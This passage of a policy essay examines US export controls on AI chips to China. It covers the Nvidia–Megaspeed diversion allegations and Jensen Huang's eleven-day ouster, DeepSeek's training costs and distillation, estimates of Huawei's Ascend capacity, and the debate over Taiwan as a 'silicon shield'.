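Thompson's own analysis of Nvidia creates a problem for that longer view. In *Obituaries*, he argues that CUDA no longer protects the company as it used to. Most developers now build on top of a finished model and never work with the software underneath. Anthropic learned to use Amazon's and Google's chips as well as Nvidia's, so its models don't depend on any one supplier. And AI has become so good at writing code that, in his view, any software advantage will eventually disappear.

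If that is right, a Chinese lab could use AI to move its software to Huawei's chips whenever it had to, even after years of buying from Nvidia. Thompson was writing about Nvidia's profits and doesn't draw this conclusion about China. He could answer that Nvidia's other advantage, its skill at connecting chips into large systems, is harder to copy, or that it is more urgent to keep selling to Chinese labs if they can switch easily. Still, CUDA was supposed to keep China dependent on Nvidia, and he no longer thinks it can hold customers for long.

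### What is known of Sharp's position

There is little public evidence of Sharp's own opinion. In the December 2025 show notes, "Andrew and Bill" discuss the H200, and the topics include "searching for arguments in support of this policy change." The episode's title refers to American concessions "piling up," so whoever wrote it was probably unimpressed by the decision.

But the notes are unsigned and appear on Bishop's site, so the skepticism may be his. The free preview lasts just under 12 minutes, while Bishop's episode list gives 65 minutes for the full conversation. The title of an earlier episode, from October 1, 2025, includes "Jensen Huang on China Hawks," which shows only that the hosts discussed what Huang thinks of his critics.

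Sharp helped lead a discussion that seems to have treated the H200 decision as hard to defend. That is far from enough to establish his position on chip sales, let alone how he thinks Washington should replace the policy.

Thompson's site lists an essay by Sharp, "Jensen Huang Was Always Going to Lose," published on Sharp Text on November 12, 2026, the day Huang resigned. The essay could not be opened, and its title is not enough to tell what he argued. Given its date, he wrote it before Huang's return, the new rental rule and the Senate hearing.

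### Eleven days in November

Chinese companies can use restricted American chips without a license to import them in two main ways. One is renting, which was legal until November 2026. A company in Singapore or Malaysia lawfully buys the chips, puts them in a data center and sells access over the internet, so the chips never enter China. The other is diversion, a form of smuggling in which an intermediary buys chips for a permitted location and someone then ships them to China.

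The scandal at Nvidia began with a customer called Megaspeed. Thompson writes in *Obituaries* that Megaspeed was officially in the rental business, but its accusers allege that chips it bought ended up in China. He also reports that its final customers were said to include the Chinese military and the technology company Alibaba, though he stresses that these are only "whispers". Jensen Huang had a relationship with Alice Huang, a Megaspeed executive, which raised the question of whether Nvidia had gone easy on a customer it should have been checking.

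Press reports also described her as a suspected Chinese spy. Reece (2026), in *The fall of Jensen Huang*, revisited the New York Times and Wall Street Journal articles that had started the story on October 29 and 30. He thought the spy narrative looked weaker in hindsight, but he did not extend that doubt to the details of Megaspeed's apparent efforts to get around export controls. Thompson, whose first summary of the affair called her a spy, later wrote that she "may or may not have been" one. Whether she was a spy has limited bearing on chip policy, because if Megaspeed sent chips to China, they are there whether or not anyone involved worked for an intelligence service.

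On November 12 Nvidia announced that Huang had resigned as president, chief executive and board member, effective immediately. Thompson, who had hoped Huang would keep his job, argued that the affairs were only the nominal reason. He thought the deeper reason was that Washington had come to regard Nvidia as a defense contractor and Huang had never adjusted to it. The board never gave this reason, but Thompson's interpretation fits the history of the A800 and the H20. Nvidia treated redesigning chips to fall just short of export limits as ordinary product planning, though a defense contractor that did the same with a weapon could expect a hostile call from the Pentagon.

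Mowshowitz (2026), in *Jensen Huang Really Liked Selling China Advanced AI Chips*, makes much more serious accusations. He alleges that Alice Huang was central to the diversion of billions of dollars' worth of chips, that Jensen Huang knew, and that Nvidia helped cover it up and obstruct investigations. He also accuses the company of a long, partly covert campaign to capture policy on chip sales to China. Mowshowitz is a committed opponent of those sales and writes like a prosecutor. Even he acknowledges that Huang had repeatedly given assurances that Megaspeed was not smuggling.

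Four days after the resignation, Washington issued a rule restricting the rental of American chips to Chinese companies, according to *No Leather Jacket Required* (Patience, 2026). In his essay, published that morning, Thompson still described such rentals as legal and said advocates of controls were seeking to restrict them.

The rule seems inconsistent with the H200 decision. Washington can't take back a chip that Nvidia has sold to a buyer in China, whereas a rented chip stays in a third country and its owner can cut off a customer in minutes. If the aim is to keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology, renting does it better than selling. The best argument against renting is that it gave Chinese companies access to Nvidia's newest chips, which the January 2026 policy would not let them buy. If the allegations about Megaspeed are true, it also gave smugglers a legitimate-sounding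 reason to order chips in bulk.

Few people expected Huang to return. On November 18, Thompson (2026), in *Nvidia Earnings; Office Convergence; OS Wars, AI Edition*, cited the company's uneventful results as a reason he probably wouldn't. Five days later, the board voted unanimously to reinstate him. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *‘I can’t wait to get back to work’* that the directors said input from the US government had left them confident he posed no national security risk. The input came from "senior levels," according to Varghese in *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*, and the shares rose more than 30%. The Pioneer's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang pulls off unlikely comeback in just 11 days* credits his return to President Trump's support and a wave of public backing.

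The board was answering a question about one man, and its statement doesn't establish where Megaspeed's chips went or how carefully Nvidia had checked. Huang faced those questions in Congress. He attended a closed session on Tuesday, December 1, and then testified before the Senate Banking Committee, according to the blog post *December 5, 2026* (Anderson, 2026). Anderson is openly gleeful about how badly it went.

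Mowshowitz, in *Congress Roasts Jensen Huang* (2026), describes senators from both parties as furious about the alleged smuggling and about years of pressure from Nvidia's lobbyists. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, confronted Huang over Nvidia's campaign against Banks's GAIN Act, a bill to make chipmakers serve American buyers before exporting to China. Mowshowitz thinks Huang antagonized the committee further when he should have shown humility, and that he quite likely lied under oath. No court or committee had found that Huang lied under oath when Mowshowitz published the piece.

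The senators would probably have been in a bad mood even if the account had been friendlier. Huang's argument for selling to China depends on Congress trusting that Nvidia's commercial interest and the national interest are the same, and that the company will keep its chips from buyers who aren't allowed to have them. The Megaspeed allegations directly damage the second claim. They don't refute the first, but legislators who suspect Nvidia of ignoring smuggling have good reason to ask for stronger evidence than Huang's word.

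Sharp and Bishop covered the subject on December 3 in an episode of Sharp China. The episode's title includes "Jensen Goes to Washington" and references to purges in China, a stock market rescue and an American warning to companies that do business in China. The listing does not include their views on Huang's week.

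## DeepSeek, Huawei and Taiwan

Both sides of the argument over Nvidia's sales assume that a country's supply of computing power largely determines how good its AI can be. In January 2025, the Chinese lab DeepSeek gave many people reason to doubt this when it released R1, a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. OpenAI had shown the first well-known reasoning model, o1, only four months earlier and kept its weights private. R1 did about as well as o1 on math and programming tests, and anyone could download it. In *Chips*, his index of Stratechery posts on the subject, Thompson describes R1 as "similar to o1, except that it is actually open."

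### What R1 showed about cost

The $5.576 million figure that alarmed investors came from DeepSeek's technical report on V3, the model it used as the base for R1. DeepSeek calculated it by multiplying the 2.788 million hours of chip time in the final training run by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. DeepSeek said the figure left out earlier research and experiments. It also left out the extra training that turned V3 into R1.

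American labs were also spending less on each training run than many people thought. Stratechery's *AI Promise and Chip Precariousness*, from February 2025, quotes a correction by Ethan Mollick, who writes about AI. Anthropic had told him that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost "a few tens of millions of dollars to train." DeepSeek's model was impressively cheap to train, but perhaps only by a factor of five or ten. A lab also needs many experiments before it knows which run to do.

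DeepSeek trained V3 on the H800, a version of Nvidia's H100 with slower links between chips. According to an issue brief from the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), DeepSeek's engineers programmed 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip to do nothing but manage communication, and wrote that code at a lower level than CUDA. Working around the slow links therefore took about 15% of each chip's processing units and a lot of skilled labor. The controls hindered DeepSeek, but not enough to keep a very good team from building a competitive model. Nvidia could legally sell the H800 in China until the rules changed in October 2023, so R1 is better evidence about the first version of the chip ban than about the stricter one that replaced it.

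Sharp and Bishop interrupted their Lunar New Year holiday on January 30 to discuss DeepSeek. The podcast directory Metacast lists the episode's topics as DeepSeek's origins, its future in China after its founder met Premier Li Qiang, and how the US government might respond. They discussed DeepSeek again a week later. Thompson's view is easier to find than Sharp's, because Thompson wrote that DeepSeek had "completely upended people's expectations" about AI and competition with China.

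Sharp publicly discussed Chinese AI fourteen months before R1, when Thompson interviewed him and Bishop about the first year of Sharp China. Stratechery lists AI in China and the chip ban among the topics. Bishop notes that they recorded the interview on the afternoon of Biden's meeting with Xi Jinping, about a month after Washington closed the H800 loophole. It is unclear from the published summaries whether Sharp thought the ban was too weak, too strict or about right.

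### Distillation

Soon after R1's release, OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on outputs from OpenAI's models. In this technique, called distillation, a developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. It is cheap because the stronger model's owner has already paid to develop a model that gives good answers. DeepSeek openly distilled R1, using its answers to train smaller models from Alibaba and Meta.

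If V3 or R1 learned partly from OpenAI's models, OpenAI bore some of the cost of DeepSeek's success. Nobody outside the two companies can say how much. Distillation gets around chip controls because the stronger model's answers arrive as text over the internet. But the developer still needs chips to train its own model and run it for customers. Distillation also works better for catching up than for getting ahead, since the stronger model has to exist first.

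Sharp and Bishop were still discussing the practice on March 5, 2026, in an episode whose title includes "Alibaba, DeepSeek and Distillation." The directory LanguaTalk lists the episode at 56 minutes. Most of the show's free previews run less than 20, so the whole conversation is probably public. The title doesn't show whether they regarded distillation as theft, ordinary competition or something in between.

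Parekh (2026), in *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse, Huawei at the Lead*, writes that Washington and the US labs cracked down in November on three American inputs that Chinese labs had relied on: smuggled Nvidia chips, chips rented abroad, and the outputs of the best American models. He writes that America's lead could grow to nine months, from between three and six. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, also gives nine months as the upper end.

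These are forecasts, but if the gap does widen, it will suggest that Chinese labs needed those inputs more than R1's admirers thought, although it will be hard to tell which input mattered most. Distillation may be the hardest to stop. A lab can close suspicious accounts, but a determined customer can open others through intermediaries, and anyone can run an open-weight model without an account. That is a slight problem for Thompson's call for open American alternatives, since DeepSeek could also distill a strong open model from the United States without paying for access.

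### Self-reliance and the Ascend chips

Beijing has responded to being cut off by trying to make everything at home, from the chips to the software that runs on them. At a Politburo study session on AI in April 2025, Xi called for self-reliance in the technology, including advanced chips. The state funds factories and presses companies to buy Chinese products even when foreign ones are better. In TBPN Digest's *Bill Bishop on why selling H20 chips to China is strategically naive* (2025), a summary of an interview that August, Bishop says officials were pressing Chinese labs to use Huawei's Ascend chips and accept slower progress for now in exchange for independence later.

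Huawei can design chips but has trouble getting enough of them made. Chris McGuire, a former State Department and National Security Council official, says in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* that in 2019 Huawei designed what was on paper the world's most powerful AI chip, and TSMC manufactured it. The US government then cut Huawei off from TSMC, and by McGuire's account Huawei produced no more AI chips until 2024. It now depends on SMIC, a Chinese manufacturer that can't buy the most advanced machines. Huawei's Ascend 910C combines two older 910B processors in one package, which together come close to Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022.

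In May 2025 the US Commerce Department warned that anyone who used Huawei's Ascend chips, even outside the United States, risked violating American export controls, because Huawei had probably designed them with American software or had them made with American equipment without the necessary license. Washington had restricted Nvidia's H20 only a month before. Chinese companies now couldn't freely buy Nvidia's chip and might be breaking American law if they used the domestic substitute, which gave them a strong argument for self-reliance.

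Sharp and Bishop opened their May 21 episode with the guidance. The show notes on Sinocism mention "caustic responses" from the Chinese side, some citing the tariff truce the two governments had just reached in Geneva. They also mention new American AI partnerships with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which might limit China's influence there. The guidance probably had more force in places like those, where data center owners have American suppliers to lose, than in China. Still, it hasn't stopped Huawei from seeking business abroad. According to TechNode, Huawei's cloud division was bringing a computing service based on the newer Ascend 950 to overseas markets on December 1, 2026.

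### How far Huawei has come

In 2025 the Commerce Department estimated that Huawei could make 200,000 AI chips a year, which now looks like a poor guide to how many it could sell. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses estimates from the research group Epoch AI that Huawei had sold 907,000 of its 910C chips and 600,000 of its 910B chips by the end of March 2026. Those totals cover more than one year, however, and McGuire says TSMC made many of the 910B processors, which reached Huawei illegally. Sales therefore exceed what Chinese factories produced.

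Cottier and Bye also estimated the capacity of one of China's largest AI data centers, at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. They counted and measured the cooling units in satellite images, calculated how much heat the units could remove, and inferred how much power the computers could draw. Four buildings had dense enough cooling for AI chips, and three seemed to be running. They inferred from Huawei's sales over time, allowing four months for installation, that the site was operating about 105,000 Huawei 910C chips and 8,000 910B chips.

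They rate a 910C at 0.76 of an H100, which puts the whole site at about 81,000 H100-equivalents. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee has about 14 times as many. The estimate has a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000, and even the top of that range is only about an eighth of Colossus 2's total. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the site will reach 141,000 in early 2028.

The Horinger campus had used only about 11% of the 907,000 910Cs sold. All of them together would amount to about 690,000 H100-equivalents, or roughly 60% of Colossus 2.

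*How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei produces roughly a twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia. This is partly because of high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of fast memory beside an AI processor, which China has not been allowed to buy since December 2024. As Chinese production grows, Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable memory to shrink from 73 times in 2026 to 11 times in 2028, but its advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory to grow from nearly 3 times to 9 times over the same period.

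Multiplying the two ratios for 2028 gives Nvidia 99 times Huawei's output. If Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic memory supply, it would have eleven times as much memory but still only about 11% (11/99) of Nvidia's output.

DeepSeek's experience with the Ascend 950 is more encouraging for Huawei. On December 1, 2026, DeepSeek published the software it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on these chips and said the chips were already handling large-scale customer traffic. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) gives figures from a two-hour sample. Requests averaged about 98,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The typical answer began after 277 milliseconds, and answers then arrived at about 138 tokens a second, which is fast enough for a commercial product.

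凤凰网's *DeepSeek开源昇腾推理代码* (2026), a report from the Chinese news site Phoenix, notes that DeepSeek's servers had already processed and stored 97.2% of the input. At full load, each chip handled 26,030 new input tokens a second. Including the stored tokens raises the figure to 929,600, which is 26,030 divided by the 2.8% of input that was new.

DeepSeek was also describing how it runs a finished model, which demands less of a chip than training one. It didn't give Huawei's share of its traffic, and the same software supports Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Still, in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, Shan and Patel (2026) expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's technology by 2028 or even 2027. DeepSeek can't buy all the computing power it needs elsewhere, and Huawei needs a leading lab to make its chips useful.

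Huang had warned that Chinese engineers cut off from Nvidia would improve Huawei's software. They are now doing so and giving the results away. Bishop was also right that labs would move to Ascend under pressure from Beijing. As of late 2026, Huawei's chips are good enough to serve customers, but there are far too few of them. This is evidence against the view that the chips were useless, and even stronger evidence against the view that Huawei was about to catch up.

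### Taiwan

Thompson sees danger as well as advantage in China being short of chips. TSMC's most important factories are within range of Chinese missiles, and a war would probably destroy them or shut them down. As long as Chinese companies also depend on those factories, Beijing has a reason to avoid such a war, an idea often called the "silicon shield." Thompson argues that the chip ban weakens this reason because China no longer gets AI chips from the factories and so wouldn't lose that supply in a war.

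Meanwhile, the United States has more and more to lose as American companies build their AI on TSMC's chips. If AI proves decisive for economic and military power, a China that has fallen behind might see destroying TSMC's factories as a way to remove the American advantage. So the ban means China would lose less by attacking Taiwan and, if the ban works, would also gain more. Thompson proposed letting China buy chips again but further restricting its purchases of chipmaking machines, which would keep Chinese companies dependent on Taiwan.

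He published this on February 25, 2025, six days after he debated Bishop on the joint episode. Sinocism's notes for that episode list topics including the ban's long-term consequences, whether "a course correction is possible," and why the situation around Taiwan was worrisome, but they don't give either man's arguments. Sharp and Thompson then discussed the essay for 86 minutes in Sharp Tech's *AI Promises and Chip Precariousness, Policy Recommendations and a Changing World* (2025). In a summary from Stratechery's *Tough Decisions and Tradeoffs*, Thompson allowed that his remedy, ending the ban, "might be a mistake" and hoped that people who wanted more controls would admit they could be wrong as well.

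The most direct reply came that August in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD*, where the host, Jordan Schneider, criticized Thompson by name. Schneider thinks AI chips would be "about the 12th thing" on a Chinese leader's mind, behind whether the army was corrupt, what was happening in Taipei, and whether the United States and Japan would fight. Thompson had accused his opponents of treating China as a prop. Schneider answers that Thompson does this himself by assuming that a China without the best chips would start a war, when it could keep trying to build better ones, as DeepSeek's engineers did.

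Two other guests questioned whether the ban had cut China off. Chris Miller, the author of *Chip War*, pointed out that most of the advanced chips China gets from Taiwan are for phones and PCs. Lennart Heim, then a researcher at RAND, added that nearly all Chinese companies could still have TSMC make chips for them, as long as the chips weren't for AI. China would therefore still lose a great deal by attacking. Schneider also suggested that the ban could make an attack less likely, because a large American lead in AI might convince Beijing that it would lose.

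Schneider is persuasive about how a leader would decide on war, but that doesn't fully answer Thompson's point. Heim accepted that the effect might exist "on the margin," and a war over Taiwan would be so terrible that even a small increase in its likelihood matters. But Schneider's deterrence argument also concerns a marginal effect, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

A more practical problem with Thompson's remedy is that it can work only if China agrees to depend on TSMC, and Beijing's handling of the H20 and H200 suggests that it won't. If Huawei eventually succeeds, China will have less to lose in Taiwan whatever American policy is. Tighter controls on chipmaking machines could delay that, but they would also give Beijing another reason to hurry.

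By January 2026 Thompson was emphasizing a different danger. According to a reader's published notes, Thompson (2026) argued in *TSMC Risk* that the main risk was TSMC's excessive caution about building new factories, rather than an invasion. He argued that this caution was already costing the big cloud companies billions in lost revenue, and that only competition from other manufacturers would fix it. If those competitors built outside Taiwan, the United States would also have less to lose in a war. But the factories would take years to build, and the United States might be less willing to defend Taiwan once it depended on the island less.
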